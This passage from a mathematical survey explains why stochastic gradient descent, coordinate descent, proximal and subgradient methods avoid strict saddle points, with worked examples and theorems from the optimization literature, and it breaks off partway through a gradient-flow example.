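y_k = (k + 1)(y₀ − S_k), where S_k = z₀/(1·2) + z₁/(2·3) + … + z_{k−1}/(k(k + 1)).

The sums S_k converge to a number S between −1 and 1. Unless y₀ = S, |y_k| grows in proportion to k. So each sequence of coin tosses has exactly one bad starting point, S, which depends on the tosses. For any fixed y₀, the probability that S equals y₀ is zero. The method therefore leaves the maximum with probability one from every starting point, including y₀ = 0, where plain gradient descent would stay.

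### Pemantle's theorem

In 1990 Robin Pemantle proved much more generally that persistent noise prevents convergence to unstable points. In one variable, with step sizes 1/k, the theorem requires that near the unstable point p the average step points away from p on both sides, and that the expected upward and downward parts of the noise both lie between two positive constants. The probability of converging to p is then zero.

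The proof compares the run's distance from p with the size of the noise still to come. The noise from step n onwards has a variance of about 1/n² + 1/(n + 1)² + …, or roughly 1/n, so its typical size is 1/√n. Wherever the run is at step n, the noise therefore has at least some fixed positive probability of carrying it to a distance c/√n from p, for a small constant c. From there the average motion is outwards, so the run can return to half that distance only if the remaining noise pushes it inwards by about the noise's typical size. With some fixed positive probability, this doesn't happen. So at every step, whatever has happened before, the probability of not converging to p is at least some ε > 0. But for almost every run that converges to p, the probability of convergence given the first n steps tends to 1 as n grows. Both statements can hold only if the probability of converging to p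 is zero.

The theorem also applies outside optimization. Suppose someone repeatedly draws three balls, with replacement, from an urn of red and black balls and adds one ball of whichever colour was drawn more often. If the share of red balls is x, its average drift is proportional to x(2x − 1)(1 − x), which points away from ½ on both sides. The share almost surely tends to 0 or 1.

### Manifolds of saddles

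In several dimensions, Pemantle's result requires the Hessian at the saddle to be invertible, so it does not cover curves or surfaces of saddles. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, removed this restriction. They define a strict saddle manifold as a smooth connected component of the set of critical points that consists of strict saddles and on which the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues stay away from zero. From any starting point, SGD has probability zero of converging to such a manifold under these conditions:

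- The step sizes are proportional to 1/kᵖ with 0 < p ≤ 1.
- The noise is bounded and excites every direction. That is, for some c > 0, the expected value of max(0, ⟨z, u⟩) is at least c at every point and for every unit vector u.
- The function f is smooth enough, its gradient is bounded and Lipschitz, and f has no nearly flat regions far away.

Mini-batch noise cannot meet the condition on directions, as stated, when a network has more weights than training examples. If f is a sum of terms in n variables, the condition requires at least n + 1 terms, because the errors of the individual terms add up to zero, so n of them span at most n − 1 dimensions. Mertikopoulos and colleagues say that n terms are generically enough, which is one too few. But the proof uses the condition only near the saddles, to show that the noise can push the iterates off a center-stable manifold.

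This manifold belongs to the continuous-time gradient flow. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out, and the iterates follow the flow more and more closely over any fixed length of time, where a step of size α_k counts as time α_k. Unlike the step maps, the flow stays the same throughout the run, so it has an ordinary center-stable manifold W near the saddles.

Let ρ(x) be the distance from x to W along the unstable directions. The flow increases ρ in the long run but may reduce it at first. The proof therefore uses an average over the recent past, a construction due to Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch:

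η(x) = ∫₀^τ ρ(Φ₋ₜ(x)) dt,

where Φ₋ₜ(x) is the point from which the flow reaches x in time t. Along the flow, η changes at the rate ρ(x) − ρ(Φ₋τ(x)), the present distance minus the distance a time τ earlier. For large enough τ, this rate is at least βη(x) for some β > 0.

If a run converges to the saddle manifold, η(x_k) tends to zero, so it is enough to show that this has probability zero. One step raises η on average by at least α_kβη − Kα_k², for some constant K, so the drift is outward except where η is smaller than about α_k. With step sizes 1/k, that region has width of order 1/k. The combined noise from later steps can move η by about 1/√k, which is much larger, so Pemantle's argument applies. If the squared step sizes have an infinite sum, as with 1/√k, the combined noise from later steps has infinite variance and η cannot converge to zero.

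This proof has no global half and does not need the Luzin N⁻¹ property. Noise keeps acting after the run arrives near the saddles, so it doesn't matter how the run got there.

### Momentum and curved spaces

Liu and Yuan (2023), in *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods*, extended the result to the heavy-ball and Nesterov methods with a constant β and steps of order 1/kᵖ, where ½ < p ≤ 1. They also dropped the assumption that the gradient is bounded, which even quadratic functions violate, and required the noise to be bounded only on bounded sets. Because their theorem holds for every starting point, it covers the usual choice of starting without momentum, x₋₁ = x₀, which the deterministic theorem does not cover.

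*Riemannian Stochastic Optimization Methods Avoid Strict Saddle Points* (Hsieh, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) covers SGD on curved spaces, in a framework that includes mirror descent, natural gradient descent and optimistic methods. The noise must again be bounded and excite every direction, but the gradient estimate may have a systematic error of order α_k. The step sizes can decrease very slowly, for example like 1/(log k)².

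Hsieh and colleagues embed the curved space in a flat space of higher dimension. There, each update is a straight step plus a correction of order α_k², which is small enough that Pemantle's argument still works. Unlike Musat and Boumal, they don't need a real-analytic retraction, because the steps they study eventually become short.

### When the noise vanishes at the saddle

SGD has no noise at a saddle where the gradient of every training example is zero. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) gave an example in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. Each training example contributes a loss hy²/2, where h is 1 or −1.2 with equal probability. The average curvature is −0.1, so y = 0 is a maximum of the average loss. With step size α = 1, each step multiplies y by 0 or by 2.2. The probability that y is still nonzero after k steps is 2⁻ᵏ, so SGD almost surely ends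 at the maximum.

The factor 0 isn't essential. With α = 0.5, the two factors are 0.5 and 1.6, so both maps are invertible. They occur about equally often in a long run, and applying each once multiplies y by 0.8. After 1,000 steps, y has typically shrunk by a factor of about 10⁴⁸. Its expected value, however, grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step, or about 10²¹ over the 1,000 steps, because y becomes enormous in extremely rare runs.

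The typical behaviour depends on the average of log|1 − αh|, the Lyapunov exponent of this process. If it is negative, y tends to zero, and if it is positive, y grows. Here it is negative for α between 1/6 and about 1.38. For small α, it is approximately

−αE[h] − ½α²E[h²],

where E denotes the average over training examples. The first term gives the growth under plain gradient descent, while the second comes from the random variation in h and always favours convergence. Smaller steps make the second term less important. In this example, step sizes that tend to zero and have an infinite sum make every run with y ≠ 0 leave the maximum.

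Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call a saddle Type II if the noise there has no component along the directions of zero or negative curvature. They argue that these saddles are common in neural networks because of symmetries, such as the freedom to swap two neurons. They also linearise the dynamics around a saddle where there is no noise at all, and show that, when the largest Lyapunov exponent is nonzero, SGD converges to the saddle in probability from every starting point if and only if that exponent is negative.

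Even a linear network with two weights u and v can have this problem. Suppose the input is always 1 and the target is 1 or −0.8 with equal probability. The best network has uv = 0.1, and the origin is a strict saddle with eigenvalues 0.1 and −0.1. Near the origin, a step of size α with target c multiplies u + v by 1 + αc and u − v by 1 − αc. With α = 0.5, one step with each target multiplies u + v by 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9 and u − v by 0.5 · 1.4 = 0.7. Both shrink, so under the linearised dynamics the weights converge to zero, where the network outputs 0 instead of 0.1. With α = 0.1, u + v grows slowly and the weights move away from the saddle.

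### A manifold for each random sequence

Randomized coordinate gradient descent picks one of the n coordinates uniformly at random and takes a gradient step in that coordinate only. At a critical point every partial derivative is zero, so no step moves the iterate, and there is no persistent noise to push it off a saddle. Chen, Li and Li (2025), in *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points*, instead construct a center-stable manifold for each random sequence of coordinates.

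For example, take f(x, y) = xy with α = 1. (The theorem requires α < 1 here, but α = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.) Each step subtracts y from x or x from y. Suppose x and y are both positive. If a step subtracts the larger from the smaller, x and y have opposite signs from then on, and every later step increases the magnitude of one of them. The run can therefore converge to the saddle only if every step subtracts the smaller from the larger, as in Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. When the steps are chosen at random, the probability that this continues forever is zero.

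We can also fix the sequence of choices and ask which starting points lead to the saddle. If the updates alternate, starting with x, these points form the line x ≈ 1.618y, where the coefficient is the golden ratio. If the method repeatedly updates x twice and then y twice, the line is x ≈ 2.414y. Each line is the center-stable subspace for its sequence.

For a general saddle with Hessian H, updating coordinate i multiplies a small displacement by the matrix I − αeᵢeᵢᵀH, so a long run corresponds to a product of random matrices. Oseledets's multiplicative ergodic theorem describes such products. For almost every random sequence ω, the space splits into subspaces E₁(ω), …, E_p(ω), the Oseledets splitting, and each subspace has its own exponential rate of growth or decay. If v is a nonzero vector in E_j(ω) and v_t is the result after t steps, then

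(1/t) log‖v_t‖ → λ_j.

The numbers λ_j are the Lyapunov exponents. If the same matrix were applied at every step, they would be the logarithms of the magnitudes of its eigenvalues. Because the coordinate choices are independent, almost all sequences have the same exponents, although the subspaces differ. The subspaces with λ_j ≤ 0 together form the center-stable subspace for ω.

The proof of saddle avoidance has four steps:

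1. The largest Lyapunov exponent is positive if α is below 1/L. As with cyclic coordinate descent, no update can increase zᵀHz, where z is the displacement from the saddle. The center-stable subspace therefore has dimension at most n − 1.
2. A version of the center-stable manifold theorem for random maps gives a surface W(ω) tangent to this subspace. A run that converges to the saddle starts on W(ω) if it also stays within a certain radius. This radius depends on ω and can shrink with time, but more slowly than exponentially.
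3. Almost every run that converges to the saddle does so exponentially fast, so it eventually stays within the shrinking radius. In the long run, at least a fraction 1/n of the steps update a coordinate whose partial derivative is at least ‖∇f‖/√n in magnitude. Near a saddle with an invertible Hessian, each of these steps reduces the gap between f and its value at the saddle by at least a fixed fraction.
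4. Every update is a diffeomorphism, so pulling W(ω) back through any finite number of steps gives a null set. For almost every sequence, the bad starting points therefore form a null set. By Fubini's theorem, the pairs of starting point and sequence that lead to a strict saddle have measure zero.

The theorem assumes that the Hessian is bounded by L everywhere, Lipschitz near each strict saddle and invertible there, so it does not cover curves of saddles. It also allows exceptional starting points, such as (1, 0) for (x² − y²)/2, where every run converges to the saddle because no update changes y = 0. An earlier theorem covered every starting point except strict saddles, but it needed random step sizes and an assumption that excludes Hessians like the one in this example.

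Chen and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to other randomized algorithms. For mini-batch SGD at a saddle without noise, the difficulty is the first step of the proof. A coordinate update with α < 1/L never increases f, but a mini-batch step is chosen to reduce the loss on its own sample and may increase f. The largest Lyapunov exponent can therefore be negative, as in the two-weight network.

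| Route | Where chance enters | Noise required | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed map | The starting point | None | Almost every start avoids strict saddles |
| Decreasing steps with persistent noise | Every step | Bounded noise that can push the iterates off the center-stable manifold | From every start, the probability of converging to a strict saddle manifold is zero |
| Random maps that all fix the saddle | The starting point and every step | None at the saddle, but the largest Lyapunov exponent must be positive | Almost every pair of start and random sequence avoids strict saddles with invertible Hessians |

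### SGD and Adam in practice

The theorems cover SGD, with or without momentum, if its step sizes decrease at a suitable rate and its noise persists near saddles. They also cover runs that begin with a constant step size and decrease it later, since the results for persistent noise hold from any starting point. Mertikopoulos and colleagues tested such a schedule on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. They let the step size fall like 1/k from several points in a constant-step run, which lowered the training loss each time.

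If the step size stays constant and the noise persists, SGD does not converge to any point, so it trivially avoids converging to saddles. Useful results for this case, such as that of Ge and colleagues, bound the time SGD takes to get close to a minimum. If the step size stays constant but the noise vanishes at a saddle, SGD can converge to it, as the examples above show.

Adaptive methods scale each step using the gradients computed so far. *AdaGrad avoids saddle points* (Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2022) studies one of the oldest of these methods. Adam, which is more popular, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, separately for each coordinate. None of the theorems in the table covers Adam. In 2021, Ziyin and colleagues constructed a problem on which AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, converges to a local maximum.

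With Adam, a limit may not even be a critical point of f. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) reports that if Adam converges, its limit is almost surely a zero of the "Adam vector field", which generally differs from the gradient. According to *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), Adam is in general guaranteed to reach only a neighbourhood of the critical points, and experiments show this behaviour even with decreasing step sizes. The same paper proves convergence to exact critical points under a strong growth condition, which forces every training example's gradient to vanish wherever the full gradient does. The noise then vanishes at every saddle, so Pemantle's argument cannot rule saddles out as limits.

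## Degenerate saddles and nonsmooth functions

The avoidance theorems so far concern saddles where the Hessian exists and has a negative eigenvalue. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, the set of starting points that lead to the saddle may have positive measure, though for some functions it still has measure zero. If the Hessian does not exist at the saddle, gradient descent may converge to it from a set of positive measure even when f decreases quadratically in some direction from the saddle.

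### The cubic

For f(x) = x³, one step of gradient descent is

g(x) = x − 3αx² = x(1 − 3αx).

If x lies between 0 and 1/(3α), the factor 1 − 3αx lies between 0 and 1, so the iterates decrease but stay positive, and they converge to the only fixed point, the degenerate saddle at 0. With α = 0.1, the iterates starting at 1 move to 0.7, then 0.553, and reach about 0.0033 after 1,000 steps. From starting points below 0 or above 1/(3α), the iterates diverge to −∞. The stable set of the saddle is therefore an interval of length 1/(3α), which grows as the step size shrinks. Musat and Boumal use the same function to show that their line-search theorem cannot extend to all saddles.

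The local half of the proof fails here because Dg(0) = 1. The only direction is a center direction, so the center-stable manifold is an interval around 0. In higher dimensions too, a degenerate saddle has no unstable direction for step sizes below 1/L, so the center-stable manifold theorem does not exclude any starting points. For example, gradient descent on x³ + y²/2 with α below 1 converges to the saddle from every point in a strip of the plane.

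It can even be hard to tell whether a degenerate critical point is a saddle. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, recall the problem of deciding whether the origin is a local minimum of xᵀAx among points with nonnegative coordinates. This is the NP-hard problem of testing whether the matrix A is copositive. Substituting xᵢ = yᵢ² removes the constraint and gives the quartic Σ Aᵢⱼyᵢ²yⱼ², whose first, second and third derivatives all vanish at the origin. The problem is easy with two variables. For example, the origin is a minimum of y₁⁴ − 2cy₁²y₂² + y₂⁴ if c ≤ 1 and a saddle if c > 1, although the Hessian is zero in both cases. With many variables, no efficient test works for every A unless P = NP, so we cannot expect a simple criterion, like the sign of an eigenvalue, to separate all degenerate saddles from minima.

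### Three factors

The function

f(u, v, w) = ½(uvw − 1)²

is the loss of a linear network with three weights in a row, one more than in the earlier example with a curve of minima. Near the origin it equals ½ − uvw plus a term of degree six, so the Hessian at the origin is zero. The origin is a saddle, since uvw takes both signs nearby.

Under gradient flow, the velocity of (u, v, w) is −(uvw − 1)(vw, uw, uv). The squares u², v² and w² therefore all change at the same rate, −2(uvw − 1)uvw, and the differences u² − v² and v² − w² stay constant. Both differences are zero at the origin, so a trajectory can converge to the origin only if |u| = |v| = |w| from the start. These points form four lines through the origin, a set of measure zero. On each line, trajectories that start where uvw < 0 converge to the origin, and those that start where uvw > 0 converge to a minimum.

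The remaining saddles are the other points on the three coordinate axes. At (a, 0, 0) the Hessian has eigenvalues a, −a and 0, so these saddles are strict. The conserved differences also show that almost no trajectory converges to them, since a trajectory can reach the u-axis only if v² = w² at the start.

Gradient descent does not conserve the differences exactly. One step multiplies u² − v² by

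1 − α²(uvw − 1)²w²,

and similar factors apply to the other two differences. Could these factors shrink the differences to zero and so let more starting points reach the saddle? Suppose a run converges to the origin without landing on it. Near the origin f falls at every step, so it must approach its limit ½ from above, which means that uvw is negative. Every late step then moves all three variables towards zero without changing their signs.

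We can name the variables so that |u| ≤ |v| ≤ |w|, and the late steps preserve this order. Each late step reduces |u| by at least α|vw|, which is at least αv². Since |u| cannot fall below zero, the sum of v² over all late steps is finite. Each late step also multiplies w² − u² by 1 − α²(uvw − 1)²v². Because the sum is finite, the product of these factors is positive, so w² − u² can tend to zero only if it is already zero. The run must therefore be on one of the four lines.

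To extend this to all starting points, we need the preimages of the four lines to be null. The determinant of Dg is a polynomial that equals 1 at the origin, because the Hessian is zero there, so it vanishes only on a null set. Hence g has the Luzin N⁻¹ property, and gradient descent avoids this degenerate saddle at every step size.

### Blowing up the saddle

Most functions have no such conserved quantities. In *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026) replace the Hessian with the first nonzero term of the Taylor expansion. Their results concern gradient flow, not gradient descent.

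Place the saddle at the origin and let P be the lowest-order nonzero term of f − f(0), a homogeneous polynomial of degree k. Write each point as rs, where r is its distance from the saddle and s is a unit vector. Then f is approximately f(0) + rᵏp(s), where p is the restriction of P to the unit sphere. To leading order, gradient flow gives

r′ = −krᵏ⁻¹p(s), s′ = −rᵏ⁻²∇p(s).

If k is above 2, both velocities vanish so fast near r = 0 that linearising there reveals nothing. But dividing both by rᵏ⁻² changes only the speed along each trajectory, not its path:

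r′ = −krp(s), s′ = −∇p(s).

These equations also make sense at r = 0, where a whole sphere of directions replaces the single point. This replacement is called the blow-up. The fixed points on the sphere are the critical points s* of p. Near each of them, r grows at the rate −kp(s*), and a deviation in direction along an eigenvector of the Hessian of p on the sphere grows at the rate −h, where h is the corresponding eigenvalue.

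If p(s*) is negative, the saddle repels trajectories in the radial direction. If p(s*) is zero or positive, some direction along the sphere has to be unstable. Achour and colleagues call a saddle weakly strict if P exists, meaning that f does not agree with a constant to infinite order, and if the Hessian of p has a negative eigenvalue at every critical point with p ≥ 0. A weakly strict saddle is tamed if the critical points of p are isolated, in which case there are finitely many because the sphere is compact.

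Every fixed point on the sphere of a tamed weakly strict saddle is unstable, and the center-stable manifold theorem gives a null set near each one. By tameness, the direction of any trajectory that stays close enough to the saddle eventually settles near one of these fixed points, so the trajectories that stay near the saddle forever start in a null set. The usual countable cover then shows that almost no trajectory converges to any saddle of this kind.

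For ½(uvw − 1)², p is −uvw on the unit sphere, which has 14 critical points:

- Four directions with |u| = |v| = |w| and uvw < 0 are maxima, with p = 1/(3√3).
- Four directions with |u| = |v| = |w| and uvw > 0 are minima, with p = −1/(3√3).
- Six directions along the coordinate axes are saddles of p, with p = 0.

The Hessian of p has a negative eigenvalue at every maximum and saddle, so the origin is weakly strict and tamed. Near each maximum, r shrinks at the rate 1/√3 while any deviation in direction grows at the rate 2/√3. The product of r² and the deviation therefore stays constant to first order, as the conserved differences require.

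For x³, the sphere is the two points 1 and −1. At 1, p is positive, but there is no sideways direction for escape, so the saddle is not weakly strict.

The definition includes every strict saddle, but the only degenerate saddles it includes are those where the Hessian is zero. If the Hessian is nonzero and has no negative eigenvalue, P is its quadratic form, so the smallest value of p is at least zero. A direction where p takes this value has no negative eigenvalue. For example, adding z²/2 to ½(uvw − 1)² makes the saddle at the origin fail the definition, although gradient flow in u, v and w does not change.

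For real-analytic functions, Achour and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, which does not assume that trajectories converge. If a compact connected component of the set of critical points consists of tamed weakly strict saddles, then the trajectories that come arbitrarily close to it start in a null set. Convergence need not be assumed because the Łojasiewicz inequality implies that such a trajectory has finite length and therefore converges. Achour and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds without tameness.

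They give deep linear networks as the main application of the conjecture, but their claim that the origin is weakly strict for any such network with correlated inputs and targets (XYᵀ ≠ 0 for the data matrices X and Y) is not true in general. For these networks, P is linear in each weight matrix, so the Hessian eigenvalues of p at a critical point s* in d dimensions add up to −k(k + d − 2)p(s*). At least one eigenvalue must therefore be negative if p(s*) is positive, but they may all be zero if p(s*) is zero. This happens for ½(u₁u₂u₃u₄ − 1)² in the direction (1, 0, 0, 0), where p is cubic in the other three variables. The differences uᵢ² − uⱼ² are still constant under gradient flow, so the flow avoids this saddle too, but neither the theorem nor the conjecture covers it.

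### Why the theorem needs second derivatives

A function with a Lipschitz gradient may lack a Hessian at some points. One might then call a critical point a strict saddle if f falls quadratically along some direction. Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that this definition is too weak, with the example

f(x, y) = (|x| + |y|)² − 2x².

Along the x-axis, f equals −x², so the origin is not a local minimum. Where x and y are both positive, the flow has velocity (2x − 2y, −2x − 2y). If a trajectory starts close enough to the y-axis, x falls to zero, and the kink in |x| then keeps the trajectory on the axis while y decays to zero. Solving the linear equations shows that this happens whenever |y| > (1 + √2)|x|. Trajectories that start on the boundary lines |y| = (1 + √2)|x| go straight to the origin. The starting points that lead to the origin therefore make up a quarter of the plane.

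The kinks are not essential to the example. The Moreau envelope of f is the function

f_μ(x) = min over z of f(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2μ).

It is a smoothed version of f with the same critical points. It is well behaved for small μ if f is weakly convex, meaning that f(x) + (ρ/2)‖x‖² is convex for some ρ. In the example ρ is 4, and we can take μ = 0.1. The envelope then has a continuous gradient with Lipschitz constant L = 10. It equals −1.25x² on the x-axis, but in the cone where |x| ≤ |y|/6 it equals

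5x² + (5/6)y².

With α = 0.05, which is below 1/L, each gradient descent step in this cone multiplies x by 1/2 and y by 11/12. The ratio |x|/|y| shrinks, so the iterates stay in the cone and converge to the origin.

The global half of the proof still works for this function, because a Lipschitz gradient and α < 1/L are enough to make the inverse of g Lipschitz. But the curvature near the origin depends on the direction of approach, so g has no derivative there, and the local theorem does not apply.

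### Shallow ReLU networks

For a finite training set, the loss of a ReLU network has a kink wherever the input to some neuron passes through zero on a training example. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022), in *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points in the training of shallow ReLU*, study a smoother case, where the loss averages over a whole interval of inputs. Their network has one input x, one hidden layer of N neurons and the output

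c + Σ vⱼ max(wⱼx + bⱼ, 0).

The loss is the squared difference between this output and a target function, integrated over the interval. The target function is affine (a straight line) but not constant.

A neuron's breakpoint is the input −bⱼ/wⱼ at which it switches on or off. A neuron that is zero on the whole interval is inactive, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its parameters is zero. If its breakpoint then moves a distance δ into the interval, the derivative of the loss with respect to bⱼ is generally proportional to δ. The gradient is therefore continuous, but its slope jumps when the breakpoint crosses the endpoint. Cheridito and colleagues call a neuron that is switched off everywhere except at one endpoint semi-inactive. At some saddles the network has such neurons, and the loss may have no Hessian there.

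Their version of the center-stable manifold theorem weakens the requirements on the map. It assumes only that g has a derivative at the fixed point z itself, that Dg(z) is diagonalisable with real eigenvalues, at least one of magnitude above 1, and that the remainder

g(x) − z − Dg(z)(x − z)

changes by at most ε times the distance moved on some ball around z, for every ε > 0. Then g may lack a derivative at other points near z, and Dg(z) may be singular. The conclusion is that all points whose iterates stay near z lie on the graph of a Lipschitz function, which is a null set. The graph-transform proof also used continuous differentiability only to obtain this bound on the remainder.

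The loss does not satisfy even these weaker conditions at a saddle with a semi-inactive neuron, so Cheridito and colleagues change the map. Near such a saddle, they also use the gradient formula for a breakpoint inside the interval when the breakpoint is past the endpoint. The modified gradient may not be the gradient of any function, but it is continuously differentiable near these saddles, and its derivative at each saddle is symmetric.

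The change does not affect any run that converges to the saddle. If a neuron becomes inactive during the run, its gradient is zero and its parameters stop changing, so it cannot converge to a semi-inactive state. The neuron must therefore stay on the side where the original and modified gradients agree. There are finitely many ways to choose which neurons to modify, so a finite union of null sets covers all cases. The global half uses the determinant argument again. Away from a null set, the modified gradient is a rational function of the parameters, so g has the Luzin N⁻¹ property for almost every step size.

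At these saddles, the modified map is also smooth enough for the Hirsch–Pugh–Shub version of the theorem, which allows a singular Dg(z) as well. The proof therefore works for ReLU networks more because of the modified gradient than because of the new theorem's weaker assumptions.

The result is that, for almost every step size, gradient descent avoids most saddles of this loss. For the target x on the interval from 0 to 1, two groups remain uncovered:

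- Saddles where every neuron is inactive or semi-inactive, and no semi-inactive neuron has vⱼwⱼ > 0. At least one semi-inactive neuron then has vⱼ = 0. The network's output is the constant ½ on the interval, and the proof finds no negative eigenvalue.
- Points where some neuron has wⱼ = bⱼ = 0. If vⱼ is not zero, the loss generally lacks even a gradient there.

With two neurons, this loss has a saddle where the output zigzags around the target. The output's slope is 2/3 on the outer thirds of the interval and 4/3 on the middle third, and the loss is 1/972. The theorem covers this saddle. The best constant output has a loss of 1/12, and no critical points have losses between 1/972 and 1/12. Cheridito and colleagues deduce that, for almost every step size and starting point, if a run's loss converges to a value below 1/12, that value is zero.

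The proof relies on a complete classification of the critical points, which is available because the target is affine. It does not extend directly to deeper networks or other targets.

### Active strict saddles

For functions with kinks, Davis and Drusvyatskiy define a strict saddle in terms of where the kinks are. They replace the gradient with subgradients. A vector v is a subgradient of f at x if f(y) is at least f(x) + ⟨v, y − x⟩, up to an error that vanishes faster than ‖y − x‖. Where f is differentiable, the gradient is the only subgradient. A critical point is a point where zero is a subgradient.

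An active manifold at a critical point x* is a smooth surface M through x* such that f is smooth along M and changes sharply off it. Specifically, the subgradients at all nearby points off M are longer than some fixed positive number. The point x* is an active strict saddle if f, restricted to M, has a direction of negative curvature at x*.

The function |x| − y² has an active strict saddle at the origin. Its active manifold M is the y-axis, where the function equals −y², and off the axis every subgradient has length at least 1. If a function f has continuous second derivatives, M is the whole space, and the definition reduces to the usual definition of a strict saddle. The function (|x| + |y|)² − 2x² has no active manifold at the origin. Its subgradients become arbitrarily short near the origin in every direction, so M would have to be a whole neighbourhood of the origin, but the function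 is not smooth there.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that such exceptions disappear under almost every small tilt. Suppose f is weakly convex and semi-algebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. Then for almost every vector v, each critical point of f(x) − ⟨v, x⟩ is a local minimum or an active strict saddle. A given problem may still be an exception, particularly if it has special structure. For example, the constrained copositivity problem has no active manifold at the origin for any matrix A.

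### Proximal methods

The proximal point method with step size μ moves from x to the point z that attains the minimum in the Moreau envelope. For weakly convex f, this point exists and is unique if μ < 1/ρ. For |x| − y² with μ = 0.1, a step from any point with |x| ≤ 0.1 leads to

(0, 1.25y).

Although f has a kink, the iteration map is smooth near the saddle, and its Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and 1.25. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that at every active strict saddle the map is smooth nearby and its Jacobian has an eigenvalue above 1. The method sends a neighbourhood of the saddle onto M, so each step from that neighbourhood minimises a smooth function on a smooth surface. The solution varies smoothly with x, which makes the map smooth, and the negative curvature along M gives the eigenvalue above 1.

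The global half still fails, because the method flattens a strip of positive area onto the y-axis. The remedy is to move only a fraction a of the way to the proximal point:

x ← (1 − a)x + a · prox(x).

In the example with a = ½, each step near the saddle multiplies x by 0.5 and y by 1.125, so nothing collapses. In general this damped method is gradient descent on the Moreau envelope with step size aμ. The gradient of the envelope has Lipschitz constant at most

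max{1/μ, ρ/(1 − μρ)},

so the familiar condition "step size below 1/L" becomes a < min{1, 1/(μρ) − 1}. Under this condition the iteration map has a Lipschitz inverse on the whole space. The envelope may lack second derivatives elsewhere, but it has them near every active strict saddle, where the local theorem needs them.

Suppose f is weakly convex and bounded below, and each of its critical points is either a local minimum or an active strict saddle. Then, from almost every starting point, the iterates of the damped proximal point method either converge to a local minimum or do not converge.

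The proximal gradient method minimizes the sum of a smooth function and a weakly convex one by taking a gradient step on the first and then a proximal step on the second. This is not, in general, gradient descent on an envelope, so Davis and Drusvyatskiy find the unstable eigenvalue differently. Along M, the eigenvalues of the derivative are the numbers γ for which a certain matrix γA + B is singular. The matrix A is positive definite, and A + B is the Hessian of f along M, which has a negative eigenvalue at a strict saddle. As γ increases from 1, γA + B eventually becomes positive definite, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero at some γ > 1, and this γ is an unstable eigenvalue of the derivative. With suitable damping, the global half of the argument works as before.

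For the prox-linear method, which handles compositions of a convex function with a smooth map, they prove only the local half of the argument. The global half would need the method's iteration map to be Lipschitz on the whole space, and they leave open whether it is.

### Subgradient methods

Proximal steps can take a lot of computation because each one is itself a minimisation problem. The subgradient method only moves against a subgradient, but its iteration map is discontinuous at a kink, so the local theorem does not apply there. For |x| − y² with a constant step size of 0.1, an x-coordinate that starts at 0.25 moves to 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and so on, jumping across the y-axis for ever. With decreasing steps the jumps become smaller, but the iterates typically never land on the active manifold.

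Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2021), in *Active manifolds, stratifications, and convergence to local minima in nonsmooth optimization*, follow the nearest point on M instead of the iterate itself. They call the sequence of these points yₖ the shadow. In the example, the shadow of (x, y) is (0, y), and each step multiplies y by 1 + 2αₖ. In general, near an active strict saddle and apart from the noise that they add to each step, the shadow satisfies

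yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − αₖ∇_M f(yₖ) + an error of order αₖ²,

where ∇_M f is the gradient of f along M. The shadow therefore moves almost like Riemannian gradient descent on a smooth function with an ordinary strict saddle.

This approximation requires subgradients near M to point away from M, so that steps against them lead back towards it. It also requires their components along M to agree with ∇_M f up to an error proportional to the distance from M. Davis and colleagues show that both conditions hold at the critical points of almost every tilted function in a broad class that includes semi-algebraic functions.

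Davis and colleagues then extend Pemantle's argument for persistent noise, using step sizes proportional to k^(−γ) with γ between ½ and 1. They assume that f belongs to the same broad class as before and is Lipschitz and subdifferentially regular. All weakly convex functions satisfy this regularity condition. For almost every tilt of f, the noisy subgradient method then either diverges or converges to a local minimum. No such theorem can hold for all Lipschitz functions, because the derivatives of a typical one can oscillate wildly, but Davis and colleagues conjecture that the regularity condition is unnecessary.

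The noise pushes the shadow off the center-stable set. Because the noise distribution has a density, it also keeps the iterates away from points where f has no gradient. Without noise, a random start would have to achieve both. Davis and colleagues write that it is unclear how to extend the measure-zero theorem for gradient descent to the subgradient method in this way.

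## From avoiding saddles to reaching a minimum

The avoidance theorem rules out strict saddles as limits, but gradient descent may have no limit, or may converge to another critical point that is not a minimum. Lee and colleagues summarised their 2016 result by stating that gradient descent almost surely converges to a local minimum or to negative infinity if every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. This summary omits some cases. For example, log(1 + e⁻ˣ) has no critical points, and gradient descent drives x to infinity while the function tends to 0.

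### What else has to hold

To get from "avoids strict saddles" to "converges to a local minimum with probability one", we need four more conditions:

- The iterates stay bounded. This holds for a coercive function if the steps are small enough that f never rises.
- The iterates have a limit. A bounded run could also circle for ever.
- Every critical point that is not a local minimum is a strict saddle. Otherwise the limit could be a degenerate saddle, such as that of x³.
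- The starting point comes from a distribution with a density.

### Approaching saddles without converging

An accumulation point of a run is a point the run comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. A bounded run has at least one, and it converges if it has only one. Musat and Boumal note that their definition of avoidance does not count runs that accumulate at a saddle without converging to it.

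The local theorem covers runs that eventually stay in the neighbourhood B of one strict saddle, whether or not they converge. The remaining case is a run that keeps moving from one such neighbourhood to another, for example by drifting along a curve of saddles.

Gradient flow can behave like this. Pierre-Antoine Absil, Robert Mahony and Ben Andrews gave an example of an endless spiral in 2005. In polar coordinates, let s = 1/(1 − r²) and define

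f = e⁻ˢ(1 − A sin(θ − s)), with A = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴),

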